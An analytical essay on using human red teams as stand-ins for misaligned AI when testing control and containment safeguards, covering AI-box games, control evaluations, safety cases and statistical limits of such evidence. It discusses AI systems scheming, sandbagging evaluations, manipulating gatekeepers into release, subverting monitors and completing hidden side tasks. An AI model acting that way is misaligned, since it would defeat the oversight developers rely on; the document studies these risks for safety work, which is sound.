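# Human red teams standing in for a misaligned AI in control and containment tests

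## What it means for a person to stand in for a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, possibly while hiding this. In case a system is misaligned, companies that run capable AI systems use safeguards such as software that monitors the system's actions, limits on what it can reach, and people who must approve the riskier steps. These safeguards have to work against a system that is trying to get past them, and ordinary use gives little evidence of whether they would. So developers and outside researchers often ask people to play the misaligned AI and attack the safeguards. These stand-ins make up the red team, and the people who design or run the safeguards make up the blue team.

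These tests range from a two-hour chat between two volunteers to three weeks inside an AI company's codebase. All of them use a person's behavior to draw conclusions about an AI, and those conclusions can be wrong even when the test is run perfectly.

### Why use people at all

The oldest reason for using a person is that the dangerous AI does not exist yet. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) made this case when machine learning research on safety was mostly limited to video games, robotics and simple grid-based toy worlds. Some problems, such as whether a person can judge the arguments of a better-informed party, may appear only in realistic conversation, which AI systems of the time could not hold. The paper therefore proposed experiments made up entirely of people, some of them playing the AI agents. It described this as a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on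 human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person operates what users take for a working machine. In the proposed experiments, the person is not hidden. AI systems now argue and write code well, so there is much less need for people to stand in for them in tests of those skills. The reason still applies to systems more capable than today's, because developers want to know whether a safeguard works before they rely on it to contain one.

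Testing a safeguard on a hostile AI is itself dangerous, because it gives the system a real chance of defeating the safeguard. This risk is no longer hypothetical. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because a real attack on a running reactor would also be dangerous, safety inspectors at nuclear power plants usually have a red team carry out modified parts of one, using as much of the real infrastructure as possible. The inspectors then estimate the rest.

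A real system might also hide what it can do. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) use "scheming" to mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. One of their threat scenarios is a system that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that evaluators underestimate its risk. If developers asked such a system to attack its own safeguard, they might get a weak attack and overestimate the safeguard. A person whose job is to break the safeguard normally has no motive to underperform, although Balesni and colleagues point out that a red team with an interest in a quick product launch may have a mild one.

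### Where the practice comes from, and the forms it takes

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal use of "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, when the red side modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and the blue side represented the United States. In the Pentagon's Sigma war games on Vietnam, high-ranking officials stood in for foreign leaders, and the organisers picked them for their expertise on those leaders. Organisers of AI tests mostly can't do the same, because nobody is an expert on the conduct of a system that hasn't been built.

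Computer security adopted the term "red team", and AI companies later did too, usually in a wide sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In most red-teaming of that kind, people attack a model as a malicious user would. When people stand in for a misaligned AI, they take the model's side and target whatever surrounds it. This has five recurring forms.

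The simplest setup is the boxing game, in which one person plays a confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who can release the AI or approve its actions. The two talk over a text channel for an agreed minimum time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out the rules in 2002 in response to people who could not imagine any AI talking them into letting it out. The AI player may not offer real-world payment, the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and both keep the conversation secret afterwards. Yudkowsky, who played the AI in the first two games, calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

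In an insider-threat exercise, people with legitimate access act as malicious employees. Such exercises predate concern about AI insiders but closely resemble the AI case. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* counts both human spies and scheming AIs as insider threats because both are authorised users who misuse their privileges, and *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025) extends the usual definition of an insider to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". At MITRE, an American research organisation, Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009) recruited 61 employees for *An Empirical Study of Insider Threat Behavior* and randomly gave each a malicious or a benign role. They used role-play because companies that have suffered real thefts hesitate to share the details. Each participant had ten hours over seven days on a monitored laptop. Those in the malicious role were to collect inside information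 on a sensitive contract for a new employer, and those in the benign role were to research a topic in the hope of promotion. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* reports on a later multi-year experiment with 150 participants.

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would prevent harm even if the AI were trying to defeat them. Usually, a human red team works out how a hostile model would behave, prompts or trains a model to behave that way, and measures how often the safeguards fail. Balesni and colleagues add a judge. The red team proposes an attack, the blue team may object that it is unfair, the judge rules on any objection, and the red team then runs the test. If the safeguards fall short, the blue team has to change them, and the rounds continue until the red team has no proposal left that the judge will accept.

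An embedded red team works inside an AI company with something like an employee's access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026. One employee of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research, which works on control, studied the software that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for signs of misalignment. They had access to the internal codebase, the monitor's prompts and configuration, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report to OpenAI dealt mainly with what fraction of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. They stood in for a misaligned AI in a looser sense than a boxing player does, because judging what an agent could do in principle doesn't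 require anyone to act it out from start to finish.

Last, a person can play a dishonest adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a judge had to answer a question about a story they had not read. A "consultant" who had read it argued for one of two answers, assigned at random, and so argued for the wrong one half the time. This setup was compared with a debate between two such experts on opposite sides. Most of the 19 participants were competitive student debaters. The human experts served as "a proxy for future, powerful AI systems". Judges found the right answer in 74% of the consultancies and 84% of the debates.

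### What a win or a failure implies

A forum post on the 2019 proposal, *[Link] OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, compared experiments of this last kind to the boxing game but said their aims differed. Yudkowsky wanted to discredit a whole class of safeguard, while the social-science experiments were also meant to produce evidence that a method works. These two aims require different assumptions about how the person compares with the AI.

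Let h be the human team's chance of defeating a given safeguard, and let a be the AI's chance of defeating the same one. Both are chances of success for someone who is trying. Balesni and colleagues write the risk from scheming as a product:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A stand-in is told to attack, so the exercise tests only the last factor. No number of wins by a human red team is evidence that any actual AI is misaligned.

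The exercise directly estimates h. Inferring a from h requires knowing which is larger. A human win is evidence about the AI only if a is at least h, since a high h then means that a is also high. A human failure is evidence about the AI only if h is at least a, since a low h then means that a is also low.

| | AI stronger against this safeguard (a ≥ h) | AI weaker against this safeguard (a ≤ h) |
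|---|---|---|
| **Human team wins** | The AI would succeed at least as often as the people did. The safeguard is not good enough for this AI. | The safeguard has a flaw, but the AI may be unable to exploit it. Its chance could be anything from zero up to h. |
| **Human team fails** | Nothing follows about the AI. Its chance could be anything from h up to certainty. | The AI would succeed at most as often as the people did. The failure is evidence that the safeguard is good enough for this AI. |

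Suppose a red team gets past a monitor in three attempts out of ten, so h is roughly 0.3. The monitor's failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1 against an AI that is better than the team at this task, and anywhere from 0 to about 0.3 against one that is worse.

The top left cell contains the lower-bound reading, that a more capable AI could also achieve what a person achieved. The bottom right cell contains the upper-bound reading, that a given AI could not achieve what a strong human team could not. The upper-bound reading is the more useful one to developers, because they would like to include it in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The bottom left cell is easy to mistake for the bottom right one, because in both a competent team makes an honest effort and achieves no breach. The two cells differ only in a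 fact about the AI that the exercise did not measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a related warning about red-teaming in general, that failing to find risks does not imply that the risks are low.

A single pairing of team and AI satisfies both conditions only when a equals h. Otherwise, nobody can count a team's wins as bad news and its failures as good news about the same system. Both readings can still hold for different systems, since a win today may be evidence about next year's models and a failure today evidence about last year's. Failures therefore go out of date. Once the AI overtakes the team, a result in the bottom right cell moves to the bottom left, even though the record of the exercise hasn't changed. Wins become more relevant as AI improves, provided the safeguard stays the same.

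"Stronger" in the table means stronger against this safeguard under these conditions, which is narrower than general intelligence. A model might write better code than anyone on the red team and still be worse at persuading a suspicious gatekeeper. The value of h also depends on how the red-teaming is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the available tools among the factors that can change the outcome. h may also go up if the same people have another month.

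The direct way to find out whether a exceeds h would be to measure a, but people stand in for the AI because nobody can do that safely or reliably. Anyone who uses either reading therefore needs separate evidence for the ordering, such as performance on related tasks or one side's clear advantage in knowledge. For the upper-bound reading, Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the red team is more capable than the AI.

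Even h is hard to estimate from a few trials. One win in one attempt proves that success is possible, but at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only values of h below 5%, and one failure in one attempt rules out only values above 95%. Ten failures in ten independent attempts lower the upper bound to about 26%, and a team would have to fail about 300 times in a row to get it under 1%. The boxing game typically produces one result per pair of players. A control evaluation can produce hundreds because a model can act out the same plan repeatedly, but those results all test that one plan and provide little evidence about plans the red team never thought of.

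People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what the exercises are worth, and there are four main views. The first is that a human win shows the least a stronger AI could do, so a safeguard that a person has beaten is already inadequate against such an AI. The second is that a human failure shows the most a given AI could do, if the team was good enough and had enough advantages, and can support a decision to deploy that AI. The third is more modest and relies on neither inequality. On this view, the exercises find faults and train defenders but measure nothing about AI. The Control Red Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar aim, looking for vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them before a misaligned agent finds them. The fourth is that people are the wrong kind of adversary, because an AI may differ from them in the kinds of things it does as well as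 in how well it does them. In that case, how h compares with a on one safeguard is a poor guide to how they compare on another.

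## The view that a human win shows the least a stronger AI could do

The lower-bound view began as Yudkowsky's side of a recurring argument in the early 2000s. His opponents wanted to seal a powerful AI inside hardware, give it one text channel to its programmers, and release it once it had convinced them it was safe. Yudkowsky told them that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than a person, would convince them whether or not it was safe. They answered that they couldn't imagine anything it could say to change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the point of the boxing game is to show that these people are wrong.

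People make the mistake Yudkowsky had in mind when they conclude that no argument could move them because they can't think of one. Their failure shows only that they didn't find such an argument, and another person may search longer or better. If that person then plays the AI and gets out, the first search missed something. Yudkowsky also claims that a smarter AI could find whatever words a human player found.

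A single game can show that imagination is a poor guide to whether a gatekeeper can be persuaded, and this needs no assumption about AI. The claim that a human win shows the least a stronger AI could do also requires the AI to be at least as good as the human player at persuading a gatekeeper. Yudkowsky can almost take this for granted, because he is discussing an AI that outthinks people by definition. For an actual system, somebody has to measure it, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

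### The rules, and whom they help

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol in July 2002, after he had won two games as the AI player. The players in those games had agreed only to secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He says he voluntarily followed the rules that the protocol later set for the AI player, and wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules in time.

| Rule | Side it helps | How |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed minimum, with two hours the suggested length | AI player | The gatekeeper can't walk away, and the AI player can't lose early. |
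| One gatekeeper decides alone | AI player | Nobody else has to agree, and the gatekeeper may not talk to friends during the game. |
| The AI player supplies the results of any test, and the AI's backstory | AI player | The gatekeeper can't announce that the AI's cure for cancer killed the patients. |
| The gatekeeper may not stall with demands that nobody can act out | AI player | If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. |
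| The AI player may lie and manipulate | AI player | The usual ethics of persuasion don't apply inside the game. |
| No real-world bribes or threats | Gatekeeper | The AI can promise the character anything, but the person typing can't pay the person reading. |
| Only a voluntary release counts | Gatekeeper | Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does obtaining something a real AI could use to escape. |
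| The gatekeeper may resist by any means | Gatekeeper | Illogic, flat refusal and dropping out of character are all legal. |
| The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules | Gatekeeper | The AI player can only argue for a different reading. |
| The AI player pays a small sum if the AI stays in | Gatekeeper | The gatekeeper has a cash reason to refuse. |
| Both keep the conversation secret | Mostly the AI player | Giving in costs the gatekeeper less embarrassment, and later gatekeepers can't study what worked. |

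The gatekeeper can refuse for no reason, which in theory outweighs any advantage the other player has. Yudkowsky doesn't claim the contest is even. He describes it as a way to resolve a disputed question, and adds that finding one player has no chance would be a legitimate answer.

The lower-bound reading depends on whether the rules make a release easier or harder than a real escape would be. Having a single gatekeeper makes it easier, while requiring a voluntary release makes it harder, sometimes absurdly so. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player reports losing despite having obtained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones, and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere. The protocol counts this as a gatekeeper victory, even though nobody would consider the AI contained.

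Later players changed the rules. Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message and browse other websites during the game. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong and the most active of the later players, banned both, saying they broke the spirit of the game (*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, 2013). The ban shifts the balance towards the AI player.

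### The record

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and David McFadzean in July 2002 with $20. Both let him out, though McFadzean knew about Russell's game and still thought nothing could persuade him. Strangers then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He accepted three of these offers after checking that the gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his total to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked how losing affected him.

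Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. In September that year Tuxedage won twice, once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who let the AI out, had played that role before and had never lost. Within weeks Tuxedage lost two more games as the AI, against players who paid $300 for a game, with $750 at stake if the AI got out. Tuxedage put the odds of winning these games at 90% and 85%. In one of them the players had reversed an important rule, so that the gatekeeper decided what was true in the imagined world. A later win as the AI brought Tuxedage's record to two wins in five games in that role, and three wins in six overall.

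In a 2015 AI box game, the person playing the AI expected to lose but got out after two hours and 32 minutes. The gatekeeper had put the chance of this at 0%. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes dismissing the idea of a game at first, believing it was impossible to lose, then agreeing to play a housemate called Ra. Datawitch let Ra out about four hours after they started. Gatekeepers have continued to win games too. In one, the AI player relied entirely on a single prepared approach, which failed at the gatekeeper's first reply, and eventually forfeited. That gatekeeper guessed that the same approach would beat about 15% of LessWrong's users.

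Nobody seems to have kept a systematic count of wins. In 2013 Tuxedage believed that only two people had ever won as the AI, then added a correction linking to another victory. A commenter under the same post recalled a series of games one person had played as the AI, probably against gatekeepers from outside the community. All of them let the AI out except one woman, who thought AI research immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. The commenter called this memory "extremely fallible", but another reader traced it to a message posted in July 2002, the same month as Yudkowsky's second game. So players had largely forgotten what may be the longest run of AI wins. A reader of Datawitch's post suspected that gatekeeper wins also go unrecorded, because gatekeepers who "predictably" win don't bother to report it, and gave his own unreported win as an example.

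There is also no record of a completed game under similar rules with a language model playing the AI. In October 2025 someone set one up with Anthropic's model Claude as the AI, but Claude declined the role in its first reply. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 120 people, comes closest to a proper trial. A language model with a hidden goal chatted with each participant for nine to eleven turns in scenarios about hiring, investing, business strategy and file access. In the file scenario, the model posed as a coding assistant and tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. Across all four scenarios, the model got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. But the participants had not decided in advance to refuse anything, and the researchers mixed in honest assistants to make them less suspicious, so the figure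 is a poor estimate of how a model would do against a gatekeeper who knows what the AI will try to do.

### What three wins in five can establish

Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal and leaves readers to decide whether such evidence is better than none. Five games are too few to estimate closely how often people give in. His three wins in five suggest a success rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. Tuxedage's two wins in five give an interval of about 5% to 85%, so we can't tell from the two records which of them was the better player.

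Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume that every game had the same odds and that the number of games was fixed in advance. Yudkowsky's stakes and opponents changed after the second game, and he stopped after two straight losses. The gatekeepers also selected themselves. At first Yudkowsky would play only people who favoured boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, while his later opponents seemed to him merely curious. Tuxedage picked the highest bidders. It's hard to say which way this biases the result, since someone who pays $300 to be manipulated for two hours may be unusually stubborn or unusually open to the experience.

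None of this matters much to the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, that no one could be talked into letting the AI out. That claim is about everybody, so one counterexample refutes it, however many other gatekeepers held out. The counterexample does have to be fair, which means that the gatekeeper honestly tried to resist and gave in because of something a real AI could also have said. After one such game, anyone who still says it can't happen needs a better reason than being unable to imagine it.

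Gatekeepers' own forecasts are more direct evidence on this than the win rate. Four gatekeepers thought they had almost no chance of losing. One player put it at 2%, an anonymous player at under 1%, and the gatekeeper of 2015 at 0%, while Datawitch thought it impossible. Two of the four lost. If each had faced a 2% risk, two or more losses in four games would happen about once in 430 tries. But selective reporting could explain the losses even if the risk was that low. At 2% a game, a hundred games would produce two losses on average, and those may be the ones people write up. Similarly, if one gatekeeper in fifty gives in to make a point about AI risk, enough games will yield a few sham wins even if no one is ever persuaded. Unreported games don't invalidate a genuine counterexample, but they make it harder to be confident that a reported one is genuine.

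Losses by AI players are very weak evidence about stronger systems, so they belong in the bottom left cell of the earlier table. A club player's failure to beat a grandmaster is no evidence that a chess program would fail. The losses do count against Tuxedage's exaggerated claim, made before the two defeats, that the game was "ridiculously easy" for the AI.

Several winning gatekeepers came away shaken, and some people treat their testimony as further evidence for Yudkowsky. Alexei, the player who had forecast 2%, afterwards gave Tuxedage an 80% chance of winning against an average person. He said that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded", which is the lesson Yudkowsky wanted to teach. But Alexei's estimate is weak evidence about average people because he formed it after an intense evening that cost $300, and Tuxedage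 raised the possibility that the gatekeepers were rationalising their purchase.

### Objections to the games

The oldest complaint is about secrecy. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread Byzantine Laser started on a science-fiction role-playing game's forum, a scientist asked why anyone should believe the games took place, since the only evidence was the word of the two players. Someone who knew some of the people involved thought they were sincere, but agreed that researchers should run the test properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. A reader of Datawitch's post suggested that the AI player might have persuaded the gatekeeper only to *say* that the AI got out, perhaps for the good of the cause.

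Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because anybody who read one could say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and learn nothing. Datawitch adds that the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Both points are reasonable but not decisive. Under another copy of Tuxedage's September 2013 post, a commenter observed that people who think themselves immune to an argument can readily see that it would work on somebody else, and the case against boxing requires no more than that. A real gatekeeper at an AI company would also have to explain the decision to colleagues afterwards, so a game that spares the gatekeeper this embarrassment leaves out something that would help to keep a real AI contained.

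Some evidence now goes beyond the players' word. Outsiders read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. The pair who played in 2015 published their log, except for a part that they lost in a computer restart and had to reconstruct from memory. An independent reader accepted the win but thought that the agreed backstory, in which competent people had built the AI, may have helped a little. One forum reader said, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but he found the log very convincing about what would happen with a real boxed AI. His reaction suggests that secrecy was the wrong choice, at least for persuading sceptics. Secrecy also withholds information that can help defenders. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage credited the win partly to what Tuxedage had already published about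 earlier games.

Critics also say that the stakes are trivial. A gatekeeper who releases the AI knows that no superintelligence will get loose, and may not care much about $10. Datawitch played for no money. In the comments, two people who thought they would hold out if it mattered each offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000. An AI player who expects to win more than one game in eleven should accept such a bet, so it would be a cheap way to test the objection. One person who replied declined because they expected to lose.

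Yudkowsky's later games are the best available answer to the objection about money, since one gatekeeper did let him out with thousands of dollars at risk. He won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes ones, but five games are too few to support the critics' claim that stakes matter. If stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random, both low-stakes games would be wins three times in ten. On the objection that the game involves no real catastrophe, Datawitch points out that it is easier for the gatekeeper in other ways, because it lasts hours instead of months of eight-hour shifts and the opponent is only human. Datawitch doesn't claim that these differences cancel out, and we can't tell from the games whether they do. A person who believed that a mistake would kill everyone might well hold out against a human player who could have beaten them with only $20 at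 stake. That would reduce h for the real situation without showing what a stronger AI could do.

Another worry is that the gatekeepers mostly come from one small community. Several commenters wondered whether LessWrong readers lose because they take strange arguments unusually seriously, and whether what works on them would work on an ordinary person. The protocol assumes by default that the gatekeeper's character knows the AI project intimately. If the forgotten series of 2002 took place as the commenter remembered it, outsiders gave in too, but that is hearsay about an unknown number of games. A better reply is that the people guarding a real system would not be ordinary members of the public either. They work at AI companies and know these ideas, and many of them probably resemble the players more than the players resemble a random sample. It is harder to generalise from Datawitch and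 Ra, who share a home, though Datawitch thinks an AI could know a person equally well from their chat logs. Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving their model each participant's personality scores, but their study may have been too small to detect one, and such scores cover much less than a friend would know.

The critics are mostly right to object to the ban on consulting anyone. One participant in Byzantine Laser's thread offered prisons as a counterexample. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release every day, and almost none succeed that way, because their guards belong to a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyalty, whereas a boxing game tests the guard without that system.

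Two pieces of evidence suggest this makes a large difference. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave participants a private adviser, a weaker language model that watched the chat and warned of manipulation, the hostile model's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. SoundLogic remained convinced for a good while that releasing Tuxedage was right, but when asked later no longer stood by the decision "after a fair bit of thought". That game might have ended differently if the rules had made the gatekeeper wait overnight and get a colleague's agreement.

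Yudkowsky's defence is that he was testing a boast that individuals made about themselves, and the format fits that boast. He also listed variants for others to try. In some, a committee of gatekeepers must agree to release the AI, either unanimously or by majority. In another, the AI may speak to each member in secret. No reports of such games seem to exist. Until somebody runs them, a human win supports the lower-bound reading only for setups in which one person can open the box alone and immediately.

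### How researchers used the games as evidence

Two technical papers on containment relied on these games anyway. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discuss how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, without letting it escape. They report that Yudkowsky convinced gatekeepers to release him even though they had a monetary incentive not to, and that others "replicated" the result. They cite the 2002 series and Tuxedage's post of early September 2013, but don't mention Yudkowsky's two losses or the two that Tuxedage reported three weeks after that post. They conclude that people shouldn't have two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI past some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level people should take great care even with its log files.

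The missing losses do little to weaken the advice on conversations, since caution requires only that a release be possible. "Replicated" is still too strong a word, because it suggests an effect of known size, and the size here is unknown. The paper also doesn't say what level of intelligence it has in mind. If the games show the least a stronger AI could do, the restriction should already apply to an AI as persuasive as a skilled human, because the players who got out were human. The paper's own example of a restriction, limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers, would by its account severely reduce the AI's usefulness. The games don't support the advice about log files, since they took place entirely in live conversation.

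The same three researchers went further in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They first write that Yudkowsky's experiment "found that human factors make containing an AI difficult", but later describe the games more carefully as "informal studies" that give reason to think so. They also say that the games provide data on the strategies an AGI would use to win its release, which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy rule. Yudkowsky published outcomes but no strategies, and although Tuxedage gave other players general advice, the logs stayed private. The paper's more useful point is that only a few people need to deal directly with a contained AGI, so a company could screen and train them. The games provide almost no evidence of how much that would help, beyond one veteran who lost and one well-prepared gatekeeper who nearly lost.

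The 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues proposes a test that avoids several of these problems. In its "red-team events", a security researcher takes the AGI's position inside a mock containment system and sees what they can do. The researcher can attack the software as well as a person's resolve, and the defenders can record the attack and repair what it broke.

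## The view that a human failure shows the most a given AI could do

When a human red team fails to defeat a safeguard, developers would like to conclude that an AI would fail too. The red team consists of people who are very good at defeating safeguards, and the developer shows them how this one works, gives them plenty of time, and lets them try again whenever they fail. If they still can't cause the harm, an AI that is worse at the task and has none of these advantages shouldn't be able to either. Control evaluations rest on this reasoning. Its main attraction is that a developer could use it without settling whether the model is misaligned, because it assumes that the model is.

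The argument holds only if h, the team's chance of defeating the safeguard, is at least as high as a, the AI's chance. Balesni and colleagues list a version of this among the assumptions behind any safety case that relies on control measures. They require the red team to be more capable than the AI at subverting those measures, since otherwise the team's failure would not be strong evidence that a scheming AI would fail. The comparison covers only this task, so a team of excellent engineers may still fall short if none of them has thought about how to attack a monitor.

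The requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because in a control evaluation people usually work out the attack and the model carries it out. The people therefore have to be ahead of the model only at thinking of attacks. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify deploying advanced AI, states that the red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with the AI at identifying strategies for causing unacceptable outcomes. To measure whether the model can carry out those strategies, the red team designs "proxy tasks" that any model able to carry out the strategies could also do. The developer trains the model on such tasks before testing it, so that a failure reflects a lack of ability, not of practice. However, the red team can't design proxy tasks for strategies it hasn't thought of.

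### Making up for a weaker team

Balesni and colleagues give four reasons why the requirement may currently hold, even for a model that is better than the red team in some respects.

The team can try repeatedly and learn from its mistakes, while an AI in real use mostly can't, because the safeguards will probably catch a failed attempt. Suppose each of the AI's plans has a 30% chance of working and each of the team's has a 10% chance. A team that tests 20 independent plans has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, while an AI with one attempt still has a 30% chance. This advantage disappears if the AI can fail without consequences. Balesni and colleagues point out that some safeguards deal with suspicious behaviour without alerting a person, so an AI could make many attempts before anyone noticed.

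The team can also use knowledge that the AI lacks, such as the company's security protocols. An AI that doesn't know how it is monitored has to guess, and a wrong guess may expose it. But an AI can gain this knowledge without becoming more capable, because AI companies use their models to write and maintain internal software. In the example that Balesni and colleagues work through later in the same paper, the agent has access to the company's code repositories and internal messages. A red team's knowledge gives it much less of an advantage over an agent like that.

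The team may also be allowed to use tools that the AI can't, such as a search engine. Permissions are the most straightforward of the four, since a team that is allowed to do everything the AI is can't have failed because of a restriction that the AI doesn't face. But permissions don't replace skill, and a person with every password can still overlook a plan that a better attacker would have seen.

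Finally, the team can get help from weaker AI systems that the developer trusts not to scheme. Balesni and colleagues say that this would "reduce the gap to superhuman capabilities". They are right to claim only a reduction, since these helpers are chosen to be less capable than the model under test. Some developers now go further and use their newest models as attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, tasks pre-release models with escaping the software that confines them, so that it can find and patch weaknesses. A newer model is a stronger attacker than a trusted older one, but it may fail deliberately, and avoiding that risk was one reason for using people.

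Nobody knows how much any of these advantages helps the red team. This hardly matters if the model is plainly less capable than the team, because the advantages only widen the team's lead. If the model is more capable, the advantages have to make up for a gap of unknown size, and there is no way to calculate how much ingenuity, say, three weeks with the source code can replace. This is why Balesni and colleagues could name no strategy for reliably demonstrating that a red team is more capable than the model. They also doubt that red teams can meet this requirement at all once AI systems become capable enough.

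*Safety Cases* similarly suggests that developers might be able to justify the assumption for moderately capable systems, given the red team's private knowledge, repeated tries and AI assistance. They might not be able to for a system with superhuman outputs, because its plans for evasion might be superhuman too. A footnote offers some hope that such a system may be unable to devote enough of its computing power to planning an evasion, but leaves open how much this would limit it. That depends a lot on the deployment, since an agent that works unattended for days has much more room to plan than a model that answers short questions.

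### What safety cases and risk reports do with the assumption

The hypothetical worked example by Balesni and colleagues shows what happens to the requirement in a finished safety case. A company wants an agent to prepare training data for other models, and worries that the agent might corrupt the data. When told to corrupt it with no safeguards in place, the agent succeeds about half the time. The red team beats the blue team's first two designs. Against the third, the automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that reach them, so about 1.5% of attacks get through (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005). The agent fails at half of those, which leaves about 0.75%, and the judge accepts the risk.

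Much of that figure depends on things the test didn't measure. The final halving assumes that the agent will keep making mistakes at the same rate throughout its year of deployment, and an agent that stopped making them would succeed 1.5% of the time. The safety case also includes the claims that the red team's attacks are as capable as a real misaligned agent's would be and that the evaluation missed no significantly better strategy. Together, these claims restate the capability requirement. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their outline omits the evidence for its claims and that finding such evidence is often an open research problem. A smaller error is that the safety case changes the test's "approximately" 0.75% to "at most" 0.75%, although an estimate of a success rate isn't an upper bound on it.

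The example also does not give the red team every advantage. Its rules bar the team from training its attacks against one component of the safeguard, because with full access even safe designs would fail the evaluation. The safety case instead relies on separate tests of whether the agent itself could evade that component. This is a sensible compromise, but it means that part of the argument does not depend on the red team's failure.

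Published risk reports also use direct evidence of a model's limits. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the existing risk of harmful autonomous action from its model Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible", based on the model's capabilities and behavioural traits as well as on the safeguards. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that causing a catastrophe through a few acts of sabotage would require a series of subtle and hard steps, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to complete them before being caught. The argument rested first on the company's security, monitoring and other checks, which make the steps hard, and then on the model's own limits, such as its weakness at carrying out long, complex plans. Anthropic judged those limits by testing the model itself rather than inferring them from a human red team's results.

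One measurement tested whether the model could complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could see its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with a real hidden goal and this level of skill would almost certainly be caught, but conceded that the test was not strong evidence and "lacks human baselines". Without a human score on the same task, nobody can tell whether the model did better or worse than a red team would. Anthropic also prompted the model without training it for the task, so a more determined effort might have raised its success rate.

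In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are some evidence of whether the model attacks, but very little evidence of whether an attack would succeed.

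The tested safeguard also has to be the one in use. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and clarified three days later that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. A team's failure against one component sets no upper limit on what an attacker could do by bypassing it. Such assessments also go out of date quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from very low to low.

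### What a run of failures can show

Suppose that a red team attacks a safeguard 60 times and fails every time. If each attempt has the same chance h of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 straight failures is (1 − h)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of h at which this probability falls to 5%:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

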